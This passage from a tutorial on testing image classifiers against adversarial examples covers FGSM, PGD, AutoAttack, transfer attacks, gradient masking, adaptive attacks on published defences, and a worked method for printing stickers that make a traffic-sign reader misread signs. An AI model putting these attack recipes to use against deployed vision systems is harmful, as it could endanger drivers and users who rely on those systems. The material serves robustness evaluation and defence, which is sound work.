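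Conditions that occur together, such as dim light and blur, need to be tested on a grid that covers their combinations. A specification that sets a separate limit for each condition permits every combination within those limits. If some of them fail, the makers have to improve the classifier or exclude those combinations from the specification.

The tester can stop raising the severity once people can no longer read the signs, which the labelling exercise from the specification can establish.

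### When people find the input ambiguous too

Any classifier that returns more than one label has a decision boundary. If someone gradually redraws a 5 as a 6, the label has to change at some point, and people may disagree about which digit they see near that point. Finding such a digit arguably reveals no fault. Brendel and colleagues make a similar point about their own attack, in which "adversarial" means only that the label has changed as the attacker wanted, even if the new label makes perfect sense to a person.

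The objection is weak when the change is too small to notice, because a clear picture of a horse does not become ambiguous after a change nobody can see. Paiton and colleagues found that for the ordinary network, even the fiftieth perturbation of a picture was generally that small. The objection is much stronger for adversarially trained networks, where the perturbations became noticeable at about the twentieth direction, and for generators such as Mimicry that change the content on purpose.

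A fixed limit on size cannot separate the ambiguous cases from the real faults. In one of Paiton and colleagues' examples, an ℓ2 change of 1.12 made a ship look like a car at first glance, while a horse was still clearly a horse after a change of 1.2. People therefore have to look at the pictures, and their answers determine how to count each one:

| What people see in the altered picture | Model keeps the original label | Model switches to the new class |
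|---|---|---|
| The original class | Correct | Fault |
| The new class | Fault | Correct |
| They disagree | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |

A stability test would miss the fault in the second row. If a change has really turned a 5 into a 6, a model that still answers "5" is wrong, but the test would record a pass. In Weißl and colleagues' ImageNet results, people recognised the original class in only 18.8% of judgements, so a report that counted every generated boundary case as a fault would greatly exaggerate the number of faults.

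Ambiguous cases are still worth keeping in a separate group. If people split evenly between 5 and 6, a system can reasonably choose either label, but not with 99% confidence. A system that can decline to answer, such as the sign reader with its "no reading" output, should often do so on these inputs.

The wording of the question can also affect the count. Merabishvili and colleagues told their two assessors the original class and asked whether the picture was a valid example of it, which makes it easy to say yes. Riccio and Tonella asked which digit people saw and how confident they were. Riccio and Tonella's question is safer because a person who does not know the expected answer cannot be led by it. Asking at least three people about each picture also shows where they disagree.

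## Stage three: searching for the worst input an attacker could send

In stage three, the tester takes the attacker's side and looks for the most damaging change that the threat model allows. For a picture x with the correct label y, the problem is to find the perturbation δ that makes

L(x + δ, y) as large as possible, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network in reasonable time, so testers rely on searches that may miss the worst input.

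### A case small enough to solve by hand

Suppose a classifier takes two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, and computes the score 2x₁ − x₂. It returns "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The picture (0.4, 0.5) has a score of 0.3, so the classifier correctly returns "cat".

The score falls when the first pixel gets darker or the second gets brighter. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε therefore does both, as far as the budget allows, and the score becomes

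2(0.4 − ε) − (0.5 + ε) = 0.3 − 3ε.

The label switches once ε passes 0.1. At ε = 0.11, the four corners of the allowed square give these results:

| Change | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.11, +0.11) | −0.03 | dog |
| (−0.11, −0.11) | 0.19 | cat |
| (+0.11, +0.11) | 0.41 | cat |
| (+0.11, −0.11) | 0.63 | cat |

A tester who tries one corner at random will miss the failure three times in four. A single uniform draw from the whole square is much more likely to miss it, because the failing inputs fill only a tiny triangle at one corner. About one draw in 215 lands in that triangle, so 100 draws still have a 63% chance of missing it.

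The attacker's advantage over random changes grows with the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, the best perturbation moves the score by εmn. Changes with random signs mostly cancel out, and for weights of similar size they typically move the score by only about εm√n. The attacker's advantage is therefore about √n, which for a CIFAR-10 picture is about 55, the same factor as in the stage-two comparison with random lines.

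Their training experiments support the same conclusion. A network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. Training such a network with random changes of +ε or −ε to every pixel lowered the error rate only to 86.2%, while training on attacked digits lowered it to 17.9%.

### The fast gradient sign method

The attacker in the two-pixel case needed only the sign of each slope. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack on any network that has gradients, the **fast gradient sign method** (FGSM):

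x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The tester runs the model once, computes the gradient of the loss, and changes every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. The tester then limits the pixels to the valid range and checks the model's new label.

For a two-class linear classifier, this single step finds the worst perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits perturbed by FGSM with a budget of 0.25.

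A neural network's slopes change as the picture changes, so a full-length step can miss. Suppose that moving an input by δ gives the score

s(δ) = 100(δ − 0.05)² − 0.1,

where a negative score means a wrong label. The score starts at 0.15 and is negative when δ is between about 0.018 and 0.082. With a budget of 0.1, FGSM goes straight to δ = 0.1, where the score is 0.15 again, and finds no failure. Random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 would find one in about a third of draws. A failed FGSM attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and a tester should never report it as the only stage-three result.

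### Projected gradient descent

**Projected gradient descent** (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each. (The name comes from descending the *negative* of the loss.) Mądry and colleagues write the ℓ∞ version as

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which brings the picture back inside the budget. The full procedure is:

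1. Start from the original picture or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, set it back to exactly ε away. Then limit every pixel to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Check the label, and save the picture if the label is wrong.
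6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times, often between 20 and 100.
7. If nothing has failed, restart from another random point.

In the two-pixel case with ε = 0.11 and α = 0.04, the first two steps lower the score from 0.3 to 0.18 and then to 0.06. The third step would bring the total change in each pixel to 0.12, so the projection reduces it to 0.11, and the score falls to −0.03. For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε.

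PGD can fail if its steps are too large or too small. In the example with the curved score, α = 0.1 makes the search jump between δ = 0 and δ = 0.1 forever, whereas α = 0.025 finds a failure on the first step. With α = 0.0001, 100 steps cover only 0.01 and never reach the failing inputs. The step size multiplied by the number of steps should therefore be several times the budget. A quarter of the budget is a sensible step size to try first, which is 2/255 for a budget of 8/255. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) compared three step sizes and found that this one worked best most often.

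Restarts help when only some starting points lead to a failure. If one in five starting points does, a single run from a random point has a 20% chance of finding a failure, and ten runs have an 89% chance of finding at least one.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The searches ended in widely separated places but reached very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much higher losses. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network. They measured its robust accuracy at 46%, and RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, lists it at 44.04%. PGD has overestimated the robustness of many other networks by far more.

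### Choosing the attacker's goal and the loss

An **untargeted** attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a **targeted** attack must produce a particular one. For a target class t, the tester computes the loss as if t were correct and steps in the direction that lowers it, so the plus sign before α becomes a minus.

The traffic-sign specification needs both untargeted and targeted attacks. For a stop sign, the attacker wants any other label, so the attack is untargeted. For a speed limit of 50, the attacker wants a higher reading, so the tester targets 60, 70, 80, 100 and 120 in turn and counts a success if any of these attacks works.

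Carlini and Wagner distinguish three ways to choose the target class: at random, the easiest wrong class for each picture, or the hardest. A success rate for targeted attacks means little unless the tester reports which one they used. Carlini and Wagner also note that an untargeted attack is a faster but often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong class and keeping the best result. Targeted attacks can therefore be worth running even when the attacker doesn't care which wrong label appears.

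The choice of loss matters as well. With more than two classes, a higher cross-entropy does not always mean a wrong answer, as the example in the opening section showed. The **Carlini-Wagner loss** instead uses the margin that guides multilevel splitting in stage one:

(highest score among the wrong classes) − (score of the correct class).

It is negative when the label is right and positive when it is wrong.

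Cross-entropy also has a numerical weakness. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 leaves every label unchanged, but in the two-pixel case it raises the lead from 0.3 to 300 and reduces the probability of "dog" to about 10⁻¹³⁰. The gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks with that probability, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. This stops PGD, as it stopped the gradient searches in stage two. The gradient of the Carlini-Wagner loss does not shrink in this way. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network on which cross-entropy failed for this reason, and dividing the network's scores by a constant made the same attack far more effective.

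The **difference of logits ratio** (DLR) loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, which makes the loss independent of scale. If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 4 and 2, the DLR is −(5 − 4)/(5 − 2) = −1/3, and multiplying all three scores by 1,000 leaves it at −1/3. This loss needs at least three classes, so it cannot be used on a yes-or-no classifier.

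Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 networks, using the same improved version of PGD. The average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 48.53% with DLR. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR, which changes one line of the attack program, lowered the measured robustness by more than five percentage points.

### Attacks without gradients

An attacker who sees only the model's scores can still search efficiently. Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a random search that needs no gradients. For an ℓ∞ budget, it starts by shifting the image's pixels up or down by ε in vertical stripes. It then picks a random square and sets the shift in each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε. The attack keeps the change only if it reduces the correct class's lead. The squares shrink as the search goes on.

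The scores help because they show partial progress. In the two-pixel case, a search that starts at the attacker's worst corner has a score of 0.63. Switching the first pixel lowers it to 0.19, and switching the second lowers it to −0.03. With 20 pixels, there are 1,048,576 corners. A tester who tries them blindly may need hundreds of thousands of queries to find the best one, but if the score is linear, switching one pixel at a time and keeping the improvements takes 21.

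A **transfer attack** needs even less access. The attacker builds adversarial examples against a substitute model and sends them to the real one. If no substitute exists, the attacker can train one on similar data, or on inputs that the real model has labelled. Carlini and Wagner recommend continuing each attack until the substitute misclassifies the input with high confidence, because these examples are more likely to work on a different model.

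Transfer attacks usually find fewer failures than direct attacks. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 64% accurate under transfer attacks but only 46% accurate under white-box PGD. A team that tested only with transfer attacks would have overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by 18 percentage points.

But transfer can also succeed where the model's own gradients mislead the search. RobustBench lists a network that adds an unusual processing block to an earlier robust network. AutoAttack measured the modified network's robust accuracy at 71.28%, compared with 66.56% for the original. When testers also tried examples built against the original, the modified network's figure fell to 64.20%. The added block had made the network harder to attack directly without making it more robust.

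The attacks make different assumptions about what the attacker has:

| Attack | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD | A copy of the model, including its parameters |
| Square Attack | The model's scores for thousands of submitted inputs |
| Boundary Attack (described under stage two) | The model's labels for many thousands of inputs |
| Transfer | A similar model or the data to train one, and as little as one query per picture |

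Hiding a model's scores prevents Square Attack but none of the other attacks. Limiting queries does little against transfer attacks. Testers normally have their own model's parameters, so they can use PGD even if they expect real attackers to have less access. This is useful because parameters may leak and because the stronger attack gives a tighter estimate of the model's worst-case performance.

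### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because many published claims of robustness depended on badly tuned attacks. It combines four attacks and leaves no settings for the tester to choose:

- **APGD with cross-entropy**, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. AutoAttack runs it once, for 100 steps.
- **APGD with targeted DLR**, which aims at nine wrong classes in turn, with 100 steps for each.
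- **FAB**, a minimum-norm attack of the kind used in stage two, which also aims at nine classes.
- **Square Attack**, with 5,000 queries.

APGD starts with a step of twice the budget. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best picture found so far. It does the same if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved then. In the example with the curved score, halving would stop the endless jumping. Each step also carries over part of the previous one, which helps keep the search moving in a useful direction.

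A picture counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet.

*RobustBench*, the software package that accompanies the ranking, includes a small demonstration by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues of how the attacks build on each other. Before any attack, the model classified 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Ordinary PGD reduced that to 29, a robust accuracy of 58%. APGD with cross-entropy reduced it to 27, and APGD with DLR then reduced it to 26, a robust accuracy of 52%.

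The full AutoAttack on the whole test set gives this model 59.53%, higher than the 52% from only two of AutoAttack's attacks, because the demonstration used just 50 pictures. With a sample that small, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the demonstration can compare attacks on the same pictures but gives only a rough estimate of the model's robustness.

The denominator matters here too. The two APGD attacks broke 20 pictures, or 43% of the 46 that the model first got right. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula that counts every wrong final answer as a success, including the four original errors, which gives 24 out of 50, or 48%.

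Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers the difference was more than ten points. They recommended it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

AutoAttack is also slow. According to *Adversarial Frontiers*, it uses up to 7,566 queries on each picture, counting each gradient computation as a query. Some researchers therefore leave parts out. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB, which was much less effective than the other attacks on the models the paper covers, and uses only a quarter of the test pictures. Its robust accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than RobustBench's. That difference is acceptable for a quick comparison, but it could change the order of closely ranked models.

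The choice of software can matter much more. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attack implementations by how close each one's robustness curve came to the best curve from all of them combined. On CIFAR-10, one library's version of APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored 26%. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A tester can guard against a weak implementation by first attacking a public model with a known score.

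### The RobustBench ranking

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to published models at fixed budgets, using the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10 and a fixed set of 5,000 from ImageNet. To enter, a model must in general have non-zero gradients, use no randomness in producing its answers, and not solve an optimisation problem to classify each picture. Defences that break these rules often only make gradients harder to use. Anyone may submit a stronger attack on a listed model, and the ranking uses the lowest robust accuracy that any test has found.

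In the versions of April and May 2026, the leading models were:

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The first is a very large network whose training data included 300 million added synthetic pictures. An ordinary network in the same table has 94.78% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

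The ranking omits at least one stronger ImageNet model. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a billion-parameter network on more than a billion web images. It reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack with the same ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, more than 11 points above the top model in the table.

Small differences near the top of the ranking mean little. The first two ImageNet models are 0.12 points apart, which is six pictures. On CIFAR-10, one network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a stronger version of APGD reduced its score to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still describes that network as the most robust because the study uses the original AutoAttack scores.

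The ranking of models also depends on the budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* compares 20 CIFAR-10 models at different ℓ2 budgets and finds that 17 of them move by at least five places when the budget changes. Researchers don't fully agree on the standard budgets either. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues' study uses an ℓ2 budget of 2, whereas *Adversarial Frontiers* uses 3.

Making a model robust usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Across 98 robust CIFAR-10 models, Bunzel found an average clean accuracy of 87.49% and an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. Their clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. For 30 robust ImageNet models, the averages were 73.12% and 46.69%, and clean accuracy was 8.5 points lower than that of the ordinary networks.

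Whether the lower accuracy on ordinary pictures is acceptable depends on how often attacks happen. The leading CIFAR-10 model is 1.1 percentage points less accurate than RobustBench's ordinary network on ordinary pictures, but 73.71 points more accurate on attacked ones. It therefore makes fewer errors overall if more than about 1.5% of the pictures are attacks of this strength. The break-even point rises to about 7% when the comparison is with the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's study, which is 99.5% accurate on ordinary pictures, assuming that classifier also fails under every attack. For most products, the share of attacked inputs is probably far lower, but one successful attack may do more harm than many ordinary mistakes.

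### Stickers, rotations and other changes outside the norms

An attacker with a sticker can change a few pixels completely, which an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 forbids. On a sign that fills a 32-by-32-pixel picture, the specification's limit of 10% allows changes to about 100 pixels. The tester can adapt PGD to this attacker:

1. Choose a position for the sticker, and let only the pixels inside it change.
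2. Give those pixels random colours.
3. Simulate about ten views of the sign at different distances, angles and brightnesses.
4. Average the gradients over these views, and use the average to change the sticker's colours.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then try other positions.
6. Print the best stickers, photograph them on a real sign, and count how often the model misreads it.

The search tries 20 positions, with 25 steps for each and ten views per step. This takes 5,000 runs of the model and 5,000 gradient computations, which together reach the specification's limit of 10,000 queries. The search averages over views because a sticker that works from only one angle may do nothing when the car moves. The photographs test whether the sticker still works with the printer's limited colours and a real camera.

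Rotation is easier to search because it has only one setting. The tester can try all 41 angles from −10 to +10 degrees in half-degree steps. Adding shifts of up to three pixels in each direction makes 2,009 combinations, still well within the limit. The tester doesn't need a gradient, and the search is almost exhaustive.

This example also shows how stage three differs from stage one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 signs each fail at just one of the 41 angles. Stage one picks angles at random and finds a failure rate of about 0.24%. Stage three picks the worst angle for each sign and finds that 10% of the signs can fail.

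A high score against one kind of input change may not carry over to others. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network got 74.4% right, while three networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. In the RobustBench ranking, those three had robust accuracies between 49% and 60%, and the ordinary network had zero. Such training does help on average across many types of corruption, so fog is an unfavourable case. But a team that bought one of these networks for its ranking could get a product that works less well on foggy roads.

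Testing against several attacks at once gives much lower scores. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models with nine attacks at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the worst attack for each model, the models did worse than random guessing. The result depends on which strengths the benchmark allows, since any model fails if the changes are large enough. Even so, it shows why a threat model should list every kind of change the attacker can make.

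### What successes, failures and certificates prove

One successful attack proves that a failing input exists. The tester should save the altered picture as an ordinary image file, reload it, and check that it is still within the budget and still gets the wrong label. Saving rounds the picture to 256 brightness levels, which can undo a very small perturbation. A person should also confirm that the original label is still correct.

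A failed attack shows only that one search found no input that fools the model. The leading model's score of 73.71% on RobustBench means that it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures, either from the start or after an attack, and that no attack has yet made it misclassify the other 7,371. New attacks can only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

A **certificate** proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the label of a particular picture. The simplest kind uses **interval bounds**. The tester gives each pixel a range and calculates the range of every later value in the network. In the two-pixel case with ε = 0.09, the first pixel lies between 0.31 and 0.49 and the second between 0.41 and 0.59. The lowest possible score is 2 × 0.31 − 0.59 = 0.03. This is positive, so the label is "cat" for every picture within these ranges.

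In a deep network, the ranges are often too wide to be useful. Suppose two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5, and the final score is 0.1 plus the first minus the second. The true score is always 0.1. Interval bounds treat the units as independent and give a range from −0.1 to 0.3, so they cannot rule out a wrong label. Neither a failed certificate nor a failed attack therefore proves whether the model can fail.

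Running both methods narrows the uncertainty. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network trained to be easy to certify. Its robust accuracy is 32.64% under AutoAttack, with a proven minimum of 32.24%. The true figure lies between the two, so only about 40 of the 10,000 pictures remain undecided. The drawback is a clean accuracy of just 44.73%. The leading network does far better under attack, but RobustBench lists no proven minimum for it.

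**Randomised smoothing** can certify much larger networks for ℓ2 budgets, but it changes the classifier. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the picture, runs the original network on each, and returns the most common label. If an attacker alters the picture slightly, the new distribution of noisy copies still largely overlaps the old one, so each label's share of the vote can change by at most a calculable amount.

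If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the winning label has a probability of at least p, which must be above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. Suppose that σ is 0.25 and the network returns "cat" for all of 1,000 noisy copies, after a separate small sample has suggested "cat" as the label to check. By the rule for runs without failures, the tester can be 95% confident that p is at least 99.7%. Φ⁻¹(0.997) is about 2.75, so the certified radius is about 0.69. With 100,000 copies that all agree, the radius grows to about 1.0.

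The method turns a stage-one count into a stage-three guarantee, but the guarantee applies only to the voting classifier, so the finished product must also run the network many times for each picture. The guarantee holds with a stated confidence rather than certainty. More noise increases σ but makes the network less accurate. The norm also matters, because an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 picture, which is well outside both radii.

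Certificates can also be wrong if the software that computes them has bugs. Talluri cites the benchmark SoundnessBench, which revealed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks. Attacking certified pictures is therefore also worthwhile. *LipShiFT* (2025) does this by running AutoAttack on a vision model designed to be certifiable. If an attack within the certified budget succeeds, either the certificate is wrong or the test software has a bug.

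## Checking whether the attack was strong enough

A classifier may have 60% robust accuracy because it resists the attack or because the attack is poor, and *Adversarial Frontiers* points out that the number is the same either way. Mistakes in the attack are easy to overlook because a bug that stops it from working gives the developers the result they hoped for. The tester therefore has to test the attack as well as the model.

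### Gradient masking

A common cause of false passes is **gradient masking**, in which failing inputs exist within the budget but the model's gradients do not lead the attacker to them. Suppose the two-pixel classifier from stage three is changed to round each pixel to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score 2x₁ − x₂. The picture (0.4, 0.5) still scores 0.3 and gets the label "cat". But a tiny change to either pixel no longer affects the score, so both slopes are zero and PGD never moves from its starting point.

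With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, PGD started from the original picture finds no failure. But (0.2, 0.7) is within the budget and scores −0.3, which means "dog". If ties count as "cat", about one in nine random points from the allowed square also gives "dog". The failures are still there, but the rounding prevents PGD from finding them.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence's design can cause masking, and a remedy for each:

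- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, often because of a step such as rounding. The attacker runs the real model forwards but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. In the example, ignoring the rounding gives slopes of 2 and −1, and four PGD steps of 0.05 lead to (0.2, 0.7).
- **Stochastic gradients** vary because the model or its preprocessing uses random numbers. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
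- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long chains of computation, such as a defence that repeatedly cleans the picture before classifying it. The attacker rewrites the problem so that the search no longer has to go back through the whole chain.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 whose designers claimed, but had not proved, robustness to white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training.

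Masking can also be accidental, as with the very large class scores in stage three.

### Signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs. Each one is a result that should not occur if the gradient attack is working properly.

| Sign | Why it suggests a weak attack |
|---|---|
| Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the gradient search must be missing failures. |
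| A one-step attack does better than an iterative one | The iterative attack could have taken the same step. It is probably getting stuck or using a bad step size. |
| Random search finds failures where gradients found none | A useful gradient should be a better guide than chance. |
| Some accuracy remains under an unlimited budget | With no limit, the attacker could replace the picture with one from another class. |
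| A larger budget does not produce more failures | Every perturbation allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one. |

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, included these signs in a longer set of checks and advised comparing attacks picture by picture. Totals can hide a problem with the gradient search. Suppose a white-box attack succeeds on 50 pictures and a black-box attack succeeds on 45, but the white-box attack missed ten of those 45. The gradient search then has a problem, and those ten pictures are the best place to look for it.

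Some published evaluations have contained such signs, but the researchers did not act on them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined a handwriting classifier that combined several networks. Its designers had reported that attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 failed to reduce its accuracy to zero, although that budget lets an attacker turn every digit into the same grey square. The classifier also used random numbers, and its answers varied so much that it misread an unaltered digit about 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed just by submitting the same picture repeatedly.

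A team that does run the checks can still run them too lightly. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports all five for a new training method:

- One PGD step left 76.31% accuracy, while 20 steps left 43.65%.
- A transfer attack left 59.17%.
- Accuracy was 43.65% at a budget of 8/255, 10.70% at 16/255, 0.49% at 32/255 and zero at 64/255.
- It was also zero at a budget of 255/255, which is effectively unlimited.
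- For pictures that survived PGD, 100 random draws each found no failures.

The effects of more steps and larger budgets are good evidence that the gradients are useful. The random search adds little evidence, because 100 draws without a failure show only that fewer than about 3% of the allowed perturbations are likely to fail. Athalye and colleagues suggest at least 100,000 draws, which would lower that bound to 0.003%. The transfer attack is also a weak check, because Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Such attacks usually can't disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. A black-box attack that queries the defended model directly, such as Square Attack or the Boundary Attack, would be a better test.

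### Designing an attack for the defence

The signs can show that an attack is failing, but the tester still has to find a better one. In an **adaptive attack**, the tester designs or revises the attack for the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues consider results against non-adaptive attacks of very limited use because existing attacks and their settings were tuned on older defences.

By 2020, most designers of new defences were reporting adaptive attacks, but many had reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences from three major conferences and defeated all of them, reducing their accuracy substantially below what the designers had claimed. They contacted every team in advance, and all accepted that the attacks worked except one, which did not reply.

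One of the 13, **k-Winners-Take-All**, tries to defend a network by deliberately breaking its gradients. In each layer, it keeps only the largest outputs and sets the others to zero. A slight change to the picture can alter which outputs are largest, which makes the loss jump. Its designers reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 50.0% with adversarial training and 13.1% without it, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

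The original evaluation had used gradient attacks with only 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. It had also included transfer attacks, but no attacks that queried the defended model for its scores or labels. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss went up and down erratically, and the attack seemed to find failures only by luck. They then plotted the loss near some unaltered pictures and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even for perturbations of less than 0.1% of the pixel range. The gradient described only the flat stretch around the current picture, not what was beyond the next jump.

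They therefore replaced the gradient at each step with the average gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the picture. This smoothed out the jumps and showed the overall direction of rising loss. After 100 steps, robust accuracy was 0.16% with adversarial training and zero without it. The attack needs about two million gradient computations per picture, far more than AutoAttack uses.

The defence had also made adversarial training less effective, since adversarially trained networks without the defence have a robust accuracy of over 40% at this budget. If masking prevents the training attack from finding inputs that fool the network, the network doesn't learn to resist them.

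Another of the defences called for a different attack, not just more computation. It was a detector that adds noise to a picture and rejects it if the class scores change too much, and its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. The classifier was unusually confident on pictures made by PGD, while those made by minimum-norm attacks were unusually close to the boundary, and the detector could recognise both kinds. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered the attacked picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture of another class. The detector caught only 17% of these pictures. When they also averaged over the noise, it caught none, and the classifier was wrong every time.

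Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Their results support this, since no single method would have worked on all 13 defences. A standard bundle such as AutoAttack is therefore not enough to test a model with unusual components. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks continue to defeat new defences. Adversarial training remains effective, but it scales poorly to large models.

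### Whether the search ran long enough

Even a suitable attack can stop too early. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the number of steps and checking that it levels off. A simpler test is to double the number of steps and see whether the attack finds more failures.

They report that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a budget of 8/255 generally level off in fewer than 1,000 steps, and sometimes in fewer than 100, while black-box attacks may need over 100,000 queries. Attacking one defence required a million steps of gradient search. Stopping at 100 steps to save time is seldom justified, because few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. They also recommend at least ten random starting points.

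The tester can learn more by recording what happens at every step of the attack. Durgule (2026, *Geometry Is Not Robustness*) did this for 20-step PGD on three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. One network was trained normally, and the other two were trained adversarially with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. For 3,000 correctly classified pictures per network, Durgule recorded the loss, the step at which the label first became wrong, and how closely each gradient's direction matched that of the previous one.

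The two adversarially trained networks had similar average losses at the end of the attack (0.388 and 0.440), but their robust accuracies under a budget of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably show how robust a network is, and that the timing of the first failure separates the networks much better.

The comparison is flawed because the loss curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1. The two networks had similar robust accuracies at that budget (72.98% and 75.26%), so similar losses would be expected. The 60-point gap appears only at the larger budget. The claim about failure timing is also doubtful for these networks. Their accuracies imply that about 85% and 89% of the correctly classified pictures survive at a budget of 0.1, so the timing can differ for only a small minority.

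The result for gradient direction is more convincing. The average similarity between successive gradients at the first step was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2, where 1 means that the gradients point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. Since the two networks were almost equally robust at the attack's budget, a tester cannot use this measure to rank models. A low value also does not prove masking. All these results come from one small network design and one simple dataset.

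These records are more useful for diagnosing the attack than for measuring the model. Tramèr and colleagues got their first clue about k-Winners-Take-All from the erratic loss. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a smaller step size if the loss keeps falling back during an attack. If the attack first succeeds on many pictures only in its last few steps, it probably needs more steps.

### Comparing the attack with other attacks

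A tester can also compare an attack with the best result that any available attack has found. *AttackBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark based on this idea. It runs many attacks on the same models, counts each run of the model and each gradient computation, and stops every attack at the same limit. It also saves the smallest successful perturbation that each attack finds, whereas many attack libraries return only the last one.

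For each picture, the benchmark takes the smallest perturbation found by any attack. These give the lowest robustness curve that the whole pool of attacks can produce. The benchmark then scores each attack as

(R − A) ÷ (R − B),

where A is the area under the attack's own curve and B is the area under the pool's curve. R is the area there would be if the model never lost any accuracy up to the budget at which the pool's curve reaches zero. An attack that matches the pool everywhere scores 100%, and one that never succeeds scores zero.

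Suppose a model has 90% clean accuracy and the pool's curve reaches zero at a budget of 2, so R is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If B is 0.6, the model's average robust accuracy over this range is 30%. An attack that scores 90.9% would give an average of about 35%, and one that scores 26% would give about 74%. These are the two scores from stage three that Cinà and colleagues found for different libraries' versions of APGD on CIFAR-10. Using the lower-scoring library would make this model look more than twice as robust as it is.

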